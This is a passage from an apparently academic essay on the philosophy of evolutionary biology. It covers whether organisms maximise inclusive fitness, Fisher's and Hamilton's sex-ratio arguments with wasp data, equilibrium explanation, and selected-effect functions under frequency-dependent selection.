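With the new goal, helping is better by 0.5 whatever the partner does, and this difference equals *rb* − *c*. Rational players would help exactly when Hamilton's rule predicts that altruism will spread.

Hamilton's own definition left out any help that an individual receives and counted only the part of the partner's fitness that the individual causes. Under that definition, an altruist scores 0.5 and a selfish individual scores 0, whoever the partner is. The simple version adds 2.5 to both scores when the partner is an altruist, which double-counts some of the benefits but doesn't affect what anyone would choose.

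### When two helpers are worth less than twice as much

Hamilton's rule in this form assumes that the costs and benefits simply add together, but often they don't. For example, if two animals bring each other food, some of it may go to waste. Suppose each member of a pair of altruists earns an extra amount *d*, which can be positive or negative. If *d* = −0.8, each earns 1.2 instead of 2.

Let *p* be the share of altruists in the population. An altruist's partner is also an altruist with probability 0.5 + 0.5*p*, and a selfish individual's partner is an altruist with probability 0.5*p*. So on average an altruist earns 0.1 + 1.1*p* and a selfish individual earns 1.5*p*. The two payoffs are equal when *p* = 1/4, and selection returns the population to that share after a disturbance.

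Rational players with the inclusive fitness goal would do something else. They would help 42% of the time:

| Goal | Altruist meets altruist | Altruist meets selfish | Selfish meets altruist | Selfish meets selfish | How often players would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1.2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Own plus half of partner's | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 42% |
| Grafen's 1979 goal | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 25% |

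The inclusive fitness goal goes wrong because the players take their partner's behaviour as given, whereas in the evolving population an individual's type is evidence about its partner's type. When a quarter of the population are altruists, 62.5% of altruists' partners are also altruists, so altruists suffer from the waste far more often than a player choosing independently of their partner would expect.

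The goal in the last row comes from Grafen's 1979 paper on Hawk-Dove games between relatives. It is a weighted average of two payoffs to the individual itself. The payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does has weight *r*, and the payoff it gets given its partner's actual behavior has weight 1 − *r*. Okasha and Martens prove that in games of this kind, the Nash equilibria of players with this goal match the outcomes of selection for any value of *d*.

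It is easy to see why this works. If a population contains strategies with shares *x*ⱼ, an individual playing *i* meets its own strategy through kinship with probability *r* and a random member of the population otherwise. Its average payoff is

*r* π(*i* | *i*) + (1 − *r*) Σ *x*ⱼ π(*i* | *j*) = Σ *x*ⱼ [*r* π(*i* | *i*) + (1 − *r*) π(*i* | *j*)]

The expression in square brackets is the goal from Grafen (1979). Selection among relatives therefore works exactly like selection among strangers playing for these adjusted payoffs, and the folk theorem applies to the adjusted game.

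The inclusive fitness goal can also fail more severely. Let *r* = 1/4, as for half-siblings, and suppose that two altruists together each gain an extra 2. Players who added a quarter of their partner's payoff to their own could all remain selfish, because a lone helper would score −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. But selection would favour altruism even when it was rare, because a rare altruist has an altruistic partner a quarter of the time and earns 4, and otherwise earns −1, for an average of 0.25.

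### Can a better Hamilton's rule rescue inclusive fitness?

Biologists can keep Hamilton's rule true in all these cases by redefining the benefit *B* and cost *C* using regression coefficients instead of fixed payoffs. These coefficients measure how well an individual's own type and its partner's type predict its fitness across the population. Altruism then spreads if and only if *rB* > *C*. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* contrasts this with a definition based on what would happen if one individual switched its behaviour. With that definition, the rule holds only if the effect of switching doesn't depend on what others do.

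In the example with wasted food, *B* is 2.73 and *C* is 1.27 when altruists are very rare. When a quarter of the population are altruists, *B* is 2.67 and *C* is 1.33, so *rB* equals *C* and selection stops. The rule is correct throughout, but *B* and *C* depend on how common altruists are. Okasha and Martens therefore deny that *B* and *C* can be part of a goal.

Paternotte thinks this is too strict. Economists already use goals that include a person's beliefs, or regret about what might have happened after a different choice. Relatedness is also a statistic about the population, and everybody accepts it as part of an organism's goal. A general formula would also help biologists find goals for new situations, where otherwise they have to guess. These points do show that goals with *B* and *C* in them are not irrational. But *r* stays at 1/2 in the example while altruism spreads, and *B*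 and *C* don't, so the original objection still stands. (If *r* changed too, Grafen's 1979 goal would face the same objection.)

Paternotte also shows that Grafen's 1979 goal works for every game with two players and two actions, but his example of it failing in a game with three actions is not convincing. In the example, one gene controls how much individuals contribute to a shared benefit, and those with two different versions of the gene contribute an intermediate amount. He finds that full contributors spread only if their share of the population exceeds a threshold that depends on *r*, whereas players with Grafen's goal could always settle on full contribution. But by his own formulas, that threshold is never more than one half, so a population of full contributors is stable for every *r*, as Grafen's goal implies. The derivation above also works for any number of actions, as long as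 strategies breed true. His intermediate contributors don't, so the game mixes the question about goals with the genetic problem that the phenotypic gambit sets aside.

The inclusive fitness goal predicts behaviour better if individuals inherit a probability of helping, instead of being altruistic or selfish for life. With *d* = −0.8 and *r* = 1/2 as before, selection now leads to everyone helping 42% of the time, as that goal predicts. Two siblings may share the same probability of helping, but one can help on an occasion when the other doesn't, so less food goes to waste. Grafen's 1979 goal also gives the right answer here, provided that "doing the same" means having the same probability of helping.

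So which goal fits can depend on whether individuals inherit actions or tendencies. But even when they inherit tendencies, the inclusive fitness goal doesn't always fit. In the half-sibling example, a mutant that helped more than half the time could invade a selfish population in which players with that goal would have no reason to change their behavior.

In groups of more than two, *r* may not contain enough information to define any goal. In *Group selection*, Matthijs van Veelen shows that relatedness can be the wrong statistic for such groups. Suppose that three individuals gain only if all of them cooperate, and that on average half of a rare cooperator's partners are relatives who share its strategy, so relatedness is 1/2. If both partners share the strategy in half of its groups and neither does in the rest, the cooperator succeeds half the time. If exactly one partner shares it in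 every group, the cooperator never succeeds.

### When relatives are also rivals

In the models so far, relatives affect each other only through the game. In nature, relatives who live near each other also compete for space. *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, 2015) includes both effects. In its model, the population lives on infinitely many patches, each with the same number of adults. Some offspring stay where they were born, others move to a random patch, and all compete for the places of adults that have died. A strategy is uninvadable if any mutant that appears in a single individual is certain to die out eventually.

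They first prove that selection maximises lineage fitness, which is the average fitness of a single mutant and all its descendants on its patch, until the last of them dies. A strategy is uninvadable if and only if no mutant has a higher lineage fitness than the residents do. This holds for any game and any strength of selection.

But lineage fitness is a poor candidate for an organism's goal, because it is an average over many individuals and generations, and no individual can choose what its ancestors did. Lehmann and colleagues describe it as the goal of a gene. They then test two goals that an individual could have. One is its own fitness plus *r* times that of its neighbours. The other is the average fitness it would have if its neighbours copied its strategy as often as they would share it through common descent.

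Neither goal works in general. At an uninvadable strategy, a very small change brings no gain under either goal, but the strategy could be a local minimum instead of a maximum. In one example with two adults per patch, each individual's effort reduces what the other gains from effort. When few offspring migrate, the uninvadable level of effort is not an equilibrium for individuals who add *r* times their neighbour's fitness to their own. In another example, each individual's effort increases what the other gains from effort, and the players have an equilibrium that mutants can invade.

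The difficulty arises because behaviour can change who lives with whom. If a mutant helps its neighbours survive, for instance, its descendants may stay together longer and so live among more relatives than the residents do. The weights in the goal then depend on the strategy that the goal is supposed to explain.

There are exceptions. If everyone disperses at random before interacting, maximising one's own fitness gives the right answer for any game. If siblings interact first and then all disperse, their relatedness doesn't depend on their behaviour, and Grafen's 1979 goal gives the right answer.

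### What organisms seem to want under weak selection

Lehmann and colleagues obtain a much more general result when selection is weak, meaning that the behaviour makes only a small difference to reproduction or survival. They also assume that the behaviour doesn't affect migration. When selection is weak, the pattern of kinship on each patch is almost the same as if everyone had equal fitness, so the weights stay fixed. Under these two assumptions, the uninvadable strategies are exactly the Nash equilibria of players with a certain goal, whatever game they play.

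With two adults per patch, the goal is a weighted sum of an individual's own payoff, the payoff it would get if its neighbour did the same, and the difference between its payoff and its neighbour's. Lehmann and colleagues call the second part "Kantian morality", after the idea of acting as you would want everyone to act. The sum includes this part because relatives often inherit the same strategy. The third part reflects local competition, since a neighbour with more offspring leaves fewer places for the individual's own.

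Rivalry can reverse the verdict on altruism. Suppose that an altruist pays 1 to give its neighbour 3, with no synergy, and that a fifth of offspring migrate. One randomly chosen adult on each patch dies at a time, and payoffs affect only the number of offspring. The formulas then give *r* = 2/3, so *rb* is 2, twice the cost. But consider an individual who decides whether to help a selfish neighbour:

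| Part of the goal | Weight | Change if it helps | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.18 | −1 | −0.18 |
| Payoff if its neighbour did the same | 0.35 | +2 | +0.71 |
| Lead over its neighbour | 0.16 | −4 | −0.63 |
| Total | | | −0.10 |

Selection opposes helping on these patches. Altruism could evolve there only if the benefit to the recipient were at least 3.5 times the loss to the helper, instead of 1.5 times. A biologist who measured relatedness but ignored local competition would wrongly expect the animals to help each other.

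Players in these models choose a strategy, which isn't always the same as choosing an action. Lehmann and colleagues consider animals that give back a fixed fraction of the help their partner last gave, plus a constant amount. If selection has shaped only that fraction, the animals behave as if each had chosen the best fraction. But we can't infer that each act of help is the best one available at the time.

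### Why the goal need not be offspring number

A sterile worker bee has no offspring, so biologists say that she maximises her inclusive fitness, rather than her number of offspring, by helping the queen reproduce. Lehmann and Rousset examine when this description is justified in populations with different classes of individual, such as queens and workers or males and females. They find that under weak selection, at an uninvadable state, each individual in each class appears to maximise its own inclusive fitness.

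The two pairs of researchers define inclusive fitness differently, which is why this result seems to contradict Okasha and Martens. Lehmann and Rousset suppose that a gene causes each individual's behaviour and that the individual's relatives carry this gene with the usual probabilities. They then ask what would happen if the gene caused different behaviour. Their measure therefore allows for relatives acting alike, which the simple sum of payoffs leaves out. Much of the disagreement over whether organisms maximise inclusive fitness is about which of these quantities should be called inclusive fitness.

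Their result also affects what field studies can show. In 2014, Andrew Bourke reviewed attempts to measure *rb* − *c* in real populations and found only a weak tendency for it to be positive. As Lehmann and Rousset point out, we shouldn't expect a positive value at equilibrium, where selection no longer favours more help or less, so Bourke's finding isn't necessarily evidence against Hamilton's theory. In the example with wasted food, *rB* − *C* is zero at the stable mixture even though altruism persists there only because partners are related. Lehmann and Rousset recommend measuring *rb* separately, since it shows how much relatives matter even when *rb* − *c* is zero.

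Lehmann and Rousset defend weak selection as an approximation by comparing it to the Newtonian mechanics that engineers used to land people on the Moon. The comparison is fair for traits with small effects. It is less reassuring for a behaviour like sterility, which drastically changes an individual's reproduction, unless sibling relatedness is fixed in a way that makes the approximation unnecessary.

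### Does an organism have only one goal?

Each of these models covers a single behaviour. We can treat a whole organism as an agent only if its different behaviours serve the same goal. Okasha calls this unity of purpose, and thinks it is what talk of goals adds to talk of functions. Each of a meerkat's traits can have its own function, but the whole meerkat sees danger and wants to warn its companions.

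Organisms can lack unity of purpose. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm, but a larger share of the surviving sperm carry those genes. The males' courtship still serves their own reproduction, but a biologist who assumed that all their traits did so would misunderstand how they make sperm.

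Similarly, an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a grazing sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite, which must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. For the rest of the day the ant forages much as other ants do. Evolution can explain each behavior, but no single goal of the ant's accounts for both.

Okasha thinks such conflicts are usually rare enough, or well enough suppressed, that the idea of a single goal captures a real pattern. Wilson replies that it is hard to say how much conflict is too much. People often have conflicting goals, and we still treat them as agents. It seems better to treat unity as a matter of degree and ask whether a conflict affects the behaviour in question.

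### Is the agent a useful fiction?

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, objects that Okasha spends too much time on whether organisms really resemble agents. Gardner argues that the concept can be a fiction and still be useful, if it helps scientists make testable predictions. For example, biologists sometimes represent the size of an animal population with complex numbers, although no real population has an imaginary size.

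Gardner thinks agents pass this test. People find some logic problems much easier when they involve agents with goals, so biologists who think of organisms as agents may notice patterns they would miss in equations for gene frequencies. They also don't have to believe that organisms are perfectly adapted, because a trait can have an optimum without being at it. A biologist can work out how the optimum should differ between two species and check whether the trait differs in the same direction.

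To work out an optimum, biologists need to know who the agent is and what it is trying to maximise. Gardner believes Fisher's fundamental theorem shows that the agent is the individual organism and that its goal is to maximise its own fitness, or its inclusive fitness when it interacts with relatives. He thinks the theorem is important because it identifies this goal, even if organisms never fully achieve it.

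The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is less comfortable with this way of thinking. He regards it as a trap that is sometimes useful but often misleads people about the foundations of evolution. According to Veit, Daniel Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith gave no examples of biologists it had misled.

In the example with wasted food, a biologist who assumed that lifelong altruists and egoists were maximising their own payoff plus half their partner's would predict 42% altruism. If she found 25%, she might conclude that the animals were badly adapted or that the population was still evolving, even though it was already at a stable equilibrium. Gardner can reply that a failed prediction is a reason to look for a better goal, and there is one in this case. But to find it, the biologist would need a model of how the behaviour evolves, so treating organisms as agents can't replace the equations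 for gene frequencies.

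## Does showing that a trait is at an equilibrium explain it?

Biologists who show that a trait is at an equilibrium often treat the trait as explained, even if they know nothing about how the population reached it. The standard example is the sex ratio. Most species produce males and females in roughly equal numbers, although one male could often fertilise many females. R. A. Fisher's 1930 argument seems to explain this without using any facts about any species' past.

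### Why sons are about as common as daughters

Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have, between them, exactly as many offspring as the females. If one sex is rarer, its members have more offspring each. Suppose there are 100 males and 300 females, and they have 600 offspring. The average male has six and the average female has two, so a son gives his mother three times as many grandchildren as a daughter does. This is how a mother of four would do in that population, and in one with equal numbers of each sex:

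| Her offspring | Grandchildren with 100 males, 300 females | Grandchildren with 200 males, 200 females |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sons | 24 | 12 |
| 2 sons, 2 daughters | 16 | 12 |
| 1 son, 3 daughters | 12 | 12 |
| 4 daughters | 8 | 12 |

If mothers differ in how many sons they tend to have, and their offspring inherit the tendency, then the tendency to have sons spreads when males are scarce. Males then become more common, and the advantage of having sons shrinks until it disappears at equal numbers. If males outnumber females, the tendency to have daughters spreads for the same reason. Selection therefore pushes the population towards equal numbers from any starting ratio, as long as both sexes are present.

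In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, the philosopher Elliott Sober traces this calculation to Carl Düsing in 1884. Darwin had published a version in 1871 that assumed monogamy, but he withdrew it three years later. Düsing used averages, so his argument holds even if a few males father most of the offspring.

Fisher added parental investment to the argument. In his version, selection equalises the total that parents invest in each sex. If a daughter takes twice as much investment to raise as a son, the population settles at two sons per daughter. Each daughter then has on average twice as many offspring as each son, which exactly offsets the extra investment. If more of one sex die after parents stop investing, the equilibrium stays the same, because the survivors of that sex have correspondingly more offspring each.

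At equilibrium, every mix of sons and daughters does equally well, so the equilibrium is not strict and doesn't determine what any particular mother does. Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, describes species of fungus gnat in which some females have almost only daughters and others almost only sons. The two kinds of female seem to be equally common, so the population has equal numbers of each sex. Fisher's argument explains this overall ratio, but not why individual females have offspring of almost only one sex.

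### Explaining a ratio without its history

Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, used Fisher's argument as his main example of an explanation that isn't causal. He thought a causal explanation would describe some earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to its present one. Fisher's argument instead shows that the population would have reached the same ratio through any of a wide range of histories, so we don't need to know which one occurred.

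Suppose two populations both have equal numbers of males and females today. One started with too many females, so a tendency to have sons spread. The other started with too many males, so a tendency to have daughters spread. Their selective histories are opposite, but Fisher's argument applies to both. This generality helps explain why so many species have the same ratio, but the argument leaves out what evolved in each population, which is what "evolved to" refers to on the selected-effect theory.

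Explanations of this kind also require that most of the histories a population could have had lead to the same equilibrium. Sober distinguished between global equilibria, which a population reaches from almost any starting point, and local ones, which it reaches only from some. For a local equilibrium, the explanation has to include something about where the population started. This is why showing that honest begging is stable doesn't explain how it became common.

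Even for a global equilibrium, we need to know what selection is acting on. Fisher's argument measures a gene's success by its bearer's grandchildren, but a gene on the Y chromosome passes only from father to son. Hamilton considered a mutant Y chromosome that caused males carrying it to have only sons. He calculated that if one male in 1,000 carried it at first, and each female had two offspring, the expected number of females would fall below one in the fifteenth generation. The population would die out even if its sex ratio had been balanced at the start.

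### Is an equilibrium explanation causal?

Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, accepts that Fisher gave a good response to the question of why the sexes are equally common, but denies that this response is a non-causal explanation. For Skow, the cause of today's ratio is that the population was never all male or all female, and Fisher's argument explains why that fact is a cause. Similarly, a rock hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second because somebody dropped it from one metre up. The law of falling bodies explains why the height matters, and we mention the law because the listener will probably ask about that next.

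The distinction is sensible, but the cause Skow picks out explains very little. Wasp populations with ten females for every male were also never all male or all female, so we have to say how wasps mate to explain why their ratio differs from ours.

Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* deals with this better by separating information about where a population started from information about the forces acting on it. An equilibrium explanation can leave out nearly all of the first kind but not the second. If a biologist said only that populations somehow end up with equal numbers of males and females, nobody would count that as an explanation. Fisher's argument is explanatory because it includes the advantage of the rarer sex, which is a causal factor even if we don't know when it operated or in which direction.

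Sober also uses causal language in his later essay on the history of sex-ratio theory, where he writes that a species' mating system affects its sex ratio the way smoking affects cancer, by making one outcome more likely. That is compatible with his 1983 view that Fisher's argument doesn't identify the particular events that produced today's ratio.

Other philosophers still disagree. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many models in which selection optimises a trait are highly idealised equilibrium explanations and don't accurately represent the causes at work. *Optimality Explanations* describes a rival view on which such models are "censored" causal explanations. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at room temperature because it has been in the office for hours, and holds that any general causal account of explanation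 should accommodate such cases.

Much of this dispute is about what to count as a cause. Biologists have a more practical worry about whether the argument's conditions ever held. As Sober says in a discussion of biological laws, we can learn from models like Fisher's what will happen if certain conditions are met, but not where or how often they are met. Fisher's model applies only if mating is random and parents differ in their mix of sons and daughters. Sober also points out that Fisher had no evidence of genes for the sex ratio when he built the model.

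Equal numbers of sons and daughters have a possible explanation other than Fisher's. Male mammals make sperm with X and Y chromosomes in about equal numbers, so we would expect a roughly equal sex ratio even if parents had never varied in the way Fisher's argument requires. The ratio fits his prediction, but it is weak evidence that the process he described produced it.

### Purpose as shorthand for a landscape

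Birch (2009), in *Teleological Explanation*, uses the same kind of reasoning to interpret claims about purpose. He starts from Robert Cummins's 2002 objection to the selected-effect theory. On that theory, "sparrows have wings for flying" implies that selection once favoured wings over some alternative because they enabled flight. But nobody thinks that a winged sparrow was born into a wingless population and its descendants took over. Selection built wings through many small changes, and each version of the limb competed only with slightly different versions.

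Defenders of the selected-effect theory could restrict it to narrower claims. Selection of red flowers over flowers of other colours can explain why a plant's flowers are red, and selection of efficient hearts over less efficient ones can explain why hearts pump well. But this restriction would exclude the most familiar claims about purpose, such as that hearts are for pumping blood and eyes are for seeing.

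Birch instead treats such claims as shorthand for a fact about the fitness landscape. We can use a bowl's shape to explain why a ball dropped into it ends up at the bottom, without knowing where the ball landed or how it rolled. Similarly, "sparrows have wings because wings enable flight" means roughly that selection led the sparrows' ancestors to wings because genotypes with wings were at a fitness peak, and that they were at a peak because wings enable flight.

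For complex traits, this has the advantage that a biologist can defend a claim about what wings are for without reconstructing every intermediate form or assuming that wings as a whole ever competed with an alternative. Like the selected-effect theory, it avoids backward causation. On Birch's reading, "wolves run fast because running fast helps them catch deer" means that as wolves evolved to run faster, slightly faster wolves caught slightly more deer.

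But the claim depends on its assumptions. Birch requires a landscape that is fairly smooth and stays much the same for long enough, a steady supply of mutations, and selection that doesn't depend on frequency. On Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes, a population can fail to reach a peak even if selection always moves it uphill. And some early steps towards wings may have spread for reasons unrelated to flight. In that case, we can still say on the landscape account that wings are for flying, because flight makes the peak high, but the account explains less about why those steps occurred.

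The sex ratio doesn't meet the last assumption. When males are rare, a mother does best by having only sons, and when the sexes are equally common, every mix of sons and daughters is equally good. No fixed landscape could represent both situations. As in the Hawk–Dove game, selection still raises a quantity, but that quantity, the share of males multiplied by the share of females, isn't any mother's fitness. Birch regards landscape explanations as a special case of the kind of explanation Sober described. They suit wings and hearts better than traits whose value depends on what others do.

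### A prediction that chance would be unlikely to match

An equilibrium explanation is easier to test if it predicts something unusual. Hamilton found such a prediction by dropping Fisher's assumption that males compete for mates across the whole population. In many parasitoid wasps, whose young feed on and kill another insect, one or a few mothers lay eggs on the same host. Their offspring mate with each other there before the fertilised daughters fly off to find new hosts.

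A mother's sons now compete partly with their own brothers. Suppose *n* mothers share a patch and have equally many offspring. One mother has a share *x* of sons and the others a share *y*, so the share of males on the patch is

X = [*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*]/*n*

Hamilton scored a mother by her daughters plus the females that her sons fertilise. There are (1 − X)/X females for each male, so relative to the number of her offspring, her score is

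W = (1 − *x*) + *x*(1 − X)/X

At equilibrium she can't raise her score by changing *x* when the other mothers do the same as she does. Taking the derivative with respect to *x* and then setting *y* = *x* gives

1/*x* − 2 − 1/(*nx*) = 0

Without the last term, the solution would be Fisher's one half. That term is what her other sons lose when she has one more son in place of a daughter, and it matters less when many mothers share the patch. Solving for *x* gives

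*x* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*

| Mothers on the patch | Predicted share of sons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (in practice, just enough to fertilise her daughters) |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 45% |
| Very many | 50% |

Hamilton called this the "unbeatable" sex ratio, six years before Maynard Smith and Price defined the ESS. For wasps, the predicted proportion of sons is slightly lower (about 21% rather than 25% with two mothers), because inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons.

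It is easy to misjudge who benefits from the bias. In an example of Sober's, each patch has two mothers. "Even" mothers have five sons and five daughters, and "Biased" mothers have one son and nine daughters. By Hamilton's measure, they score:

| | Sharing with an Even mother | Sharing with a Biased mother |
|---|---|---|
| Even mother | 10 | 16.7 |
| Biased mother | 11.3 | 18 |

Whoever shares her patch, a mother does better by being Biased than by being Even, so the bias spreads. But when a Biased and an Even mother share a patch, the Even mother scores 16.7 and the Biased mother 11.3, which is why Sober calls the bias altruistic. A biologist who compared only mothers on the same patch would expect selection to remove the bias.

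### How well do real sex ratios fit?

Hamilton compared his theory with published counts of insects and mites. Where siblings usually mate with each other, he expected mothers to have very few sons. Where the young leave before mating, he expected equal numbers, even if each male could mate with several females:

| Species | Where mating happens | Predicted share of males | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
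| *Melittobia acasta* (parasitoid wasp) | In the host's cocoon | Very low | About 2% |
| *Blastophaga psenes* (fig wasp) | Inside the fig | Very low | About 9% |
| *Nasonia vitripennis* (parasitoid wasp) | Just outside the host | Very low | About 10% |
| *Poecilips gedeanus* (bark beetle) | Before leaving the birthplace | Very low | 11% (21 of 196) |
| *Carposinus perakensis* (bark beetle) | Probably in the new nest | 50% | 45% (26 of 58) |
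| *Dendroctonus monticolae* (bark beetle) | Nearly always after leaving | 50% | About a third |

The pattern is impressive, especially since *Poecilips* and *Carposinus* are close relatives. In some other bark beetles, up to eight females join a single male in his burrow. These species could manage with far fewer males, but about half of their young are male and many males die without mating. Fisher's argument predicts this even ratio, which would be hard to explain if selection adjusted the ratio for the good of the species.

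The last beetle in the table doesn't fit. One researcher found that fewer than 1% of its females had mated before leaving, far too few to account for the shortage of males, though Hamilton wondered whether that sample was typical. The fig wasp figure is only a loose test. If one mother had laid all the eggs in the fig, she would have needed fewer sons than were found, but if two had shared it, the formula predicts more. We can't say how far off the prediction is without knowing how many mothers laid eggs there.

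Biologists have since tested the theory more directly by varying the number of mothers or comparing related species. In the parasitoid *Pachycrepoideus vindemmiae*, females that laid eggs in pairs had a larger share of sons than females that laid alone. This difference was in the direction the theory predicts, but it appeared only after the first day. In *Nasonia giraulti*, brothers and sisters often mate before leaving the host, and lone mothers have a smaller share of sons than lone mothers of two related species, as the theory predicts. Taylor (1993), in *Female biased sex ratios under local mate competition*, concluded that experiments by Nadel and Luck on another small wasp confirmed the theory.

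Field studies can also check the assumptions. *Genetic structure of natural Nasonia vitripennis populations* (2008) found that the amount of inbreeding in two wild populations fitted the average number of mothers per patch. In *Facultative Sex Ratio Adjustment in Natural Populations of Wasps*, Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues (2008) used genetic markers to work out which wild mother had laid which eggs. They could then test more detailed models, such as those in which a mother responds to how many eggs the others have laid. Biologists had mostly tested such models in the laboratory or not at all.

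The detailed models have had mixed success. For example, if mothers lay at different times, the later sons compete with males that emerged earlier, so they compete less with their own brothers. A model can include this, but *Sex ratios under asymmetrical local mate competition* (2006) reports that results in *Nasonia vitripennis* didn't always match the predicted numbers. Some mismatches may occur because a wasp needs sperm to produce a daughter, so a mother who is running out of sperm will have more sons than is best for her.

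The theory therefore predicts which way a sex ratio will shift much better than it predicts the exact ratio. A shift in response to the number of mothers is also stronger evidence than a single ratio that matches the prediction. Many things could give a species a fixed shortage of males, but few would make mothers have more sons when other mothers are present.

### How often does being rare help?

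Fisher's equilibrium is stable because the rarer sex has an advantage. Many other explanations of stable mixtures, including that of Hawks and Doves, also require each type to do better when it is rare. Gómez-Llano, Bassar and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analytical evidence for frequency-dependent selection across the tree of life*, looked for this pattern in 747 measurements from 101 studies of 67 species. Each study measured fitness, or a component of it such as survival, for at least one type when that type was more common and when it was less common.

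Types did worse on average when they were common, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. After allowing for the relatedness of the species, the average effect was −0.47 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.23 to 0.52. The advantage of being rare was statistically significant in laboratory experiments but not in field experiments, and observations in the field suggested a slight advantage to being common. The average size of the effect, regardless of direction, was a moderate 0.59, so how common a type is often affects how well it does, but sometimes being common helps.

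We can't infer from these figures what share of traits in nature are under this kind of selection. Gómez-Llano and colleagues suspect that researchers choose species in which they already expect to find it, which would make it look more common than it is. But changing weather and other conditions may hide it in the field. So for most traits, a biologist who explains a stable mixture by the advantage of being rare needs to measure that advantage in that population. The sex ratio is a safer case, because everyone has one mother and one father, so the rarer sex must have more offspring on average.

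### What a good match leaves open

If a wasp's sex ratio matches Hamilton's prediction and changes with the number of mothers, we can reasonably conclude that selection maintains the ratio. The match doesn't show what ratio the wasp's ancestors had, or whether the proportion of sons has since risen or fallen.

The equilibrium is even less informative about the origin of the mechanism that makes such ratios possible. In wasps, fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, so a mother can have few sons by fertilising most of her eggs. Hamilton considered two histories. The ancestors of such species might already have had this mechanism, which happened to suit them to life on small, isolated patches, or the mechanism might have evolved as they took up that way of life. He thought the second was plausible for the ancestors of several groups. Only in the second history could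 producing few sons be part of the reason the mechanism evolved, but the equilibrium is the same in both. To tell them apart, biologists would need evidence about whether the mechanism or the way of life came first.

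## Does a trait have a function when its advantage depends on how common it is?

On the selected-effect theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. This is easy to apply to a trait that selection has always favoured, but selection favours a tendency to have sons only while males are scarce, and a Hawk's aggression only while Hawks are scarce. Christie and colleagues argue that the effect the theory identifies as the function of such a trait doesn't explain why the trait is there. Selected effects were supposed to differ from a trait's other useful effects by explaining this, so if the argument is right, the theory loses its main advantage over its rivals.

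### Why are a quarter of the finches red-headed?

Christie and colleagues' main example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Some of these birds have red heads and others have black. Red-heads produce more testosterone and certain stress hormones. These hormones make them aggressive, and they drive black-heads out of the holes where both kinds nest. But the more red-heads there are, the more they fight each other, and the less time and energy they have for their young. Black-heads put more into parenting and raise more successful broods. In the wild there are about three black-heads to every red-head. Christie and colleagues treat the red-heads as Hawks and the black-heads as Doves. The proportions happen to match those in the earlier example, so we can use its payoffs here too.

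Philosophers have defined selected-effect functions in several ways, so Christie and colleagues boiled the leading definitions down to one. It applies to a variant of a trait that today's individuals inherited from ancestors who also had it. The variant has the effect F as its function if and only if:

1. Some ancestral populations also contained other variants of the trait.
2. Having this variant made some ancestors more likely to produce F than individuals with other variants.
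3. Producing F gave some of these ancestors more offspring than they would have had with another variant that existed at the time.
4. Selection for the variant, because of this advantage, has influenced how common it is today.

If the variant is high hormone levels and F is defeating rivals for nest holes, the red-heads meet all four conditions. So their high hormone levels are for defeating rivals, and the black-heads' lower levels are for saving resources to raise young. Neither answer sounds wrong, but Christie and colleagues object that the first doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds are red-headed. To explain that, we need to know that each type does better when it is rare, and that the two do equally well at that proportion.

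In the Hawk–Dove game, if the prize is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 8 from the payoff, the population settles at one-quarter Hawks. If an injury subtracts only 1, a Hawk does better than a Dove against either opponent, so Hawks take over. The function of aggression is to win the prize in both populations, so we can't use that function to tell the populations apart.

Christie and colleagues think the function is also a poor answer to the simpler question of why there are any red-heads at all, which a defender of the theory could fall back on. In the model that biologists built for these finches, under some conditions red-heads can take nest holes and breed fairly well but can't keep a population going without black-heads, so they exist partly because black-heads do.

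### Stripes that work only while they are rare

Another of their examples is hypothetical. Biting flies avoid landing on striped coats, which is the leading explanation of why zebras have stripes. Suppose the flies' preference never changes. A striped mutant gets fewer bites than plain zebras and leaves more offspring, and stripes spread until every zebra has them. The selected-effect theory works well in this case, because "to deter flies" is a fair summary of what happened.

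Now suppose that the flies evolve too, and that each fly specialises on either plain or striped animals. Specialists on the more common pattern find more food, so they spread. Stripes then reduce bites only while most of the animals nearby are plain. If zebras are the flies' only hosts and both species evolve at similar speeds, stripes become common, flies that specialise on stripes spread, and stripes become rare again, in a repeating cycle. About half of the time, striped animals get more bites than plain ones. Yet under the four conditions, the function of stripes is to reduce bites whether or not the flies evolve. Christie and colleagues don't claim that this happened to real zebras, but chose the example because hosts and parasites often evolve in such cycles.

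They also describe a population in which red-headed finches' aggression would have no function. Suppose red-heads settle an empty area with so many nest holes that they rarely need to fight. Later a few black-heads arrive and spread until they outnumber red-heads by the usual three to one. Red-heads do worse than black-heads the whole time their share is falling from 100% to 25%, so Christie and colleagues argue that the third condition fails. These red-heads would behave exactly like any others, but winning nest holes wouldn't be the function of their aggression.

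This is less clear than it looks, because the third condition requires only that *some* ancestors gained from producing the effect, and some did. Even while the share of Hawks is falling, a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2, where a Dove in its place would have got 1. These gains also affected the final share of Hawks. If a Hawk got only 1 from meeting a Dove, Hawks would earn 1 − 4*p* on average and Doves 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of Hawks. That share would then fall to zero instead of stopping at a quarter.

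### Okasha's reply

In *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, Okasha (2022) agrees that philosophers have developed the theory with simple cases in mind, but thinks it can handle the finches.

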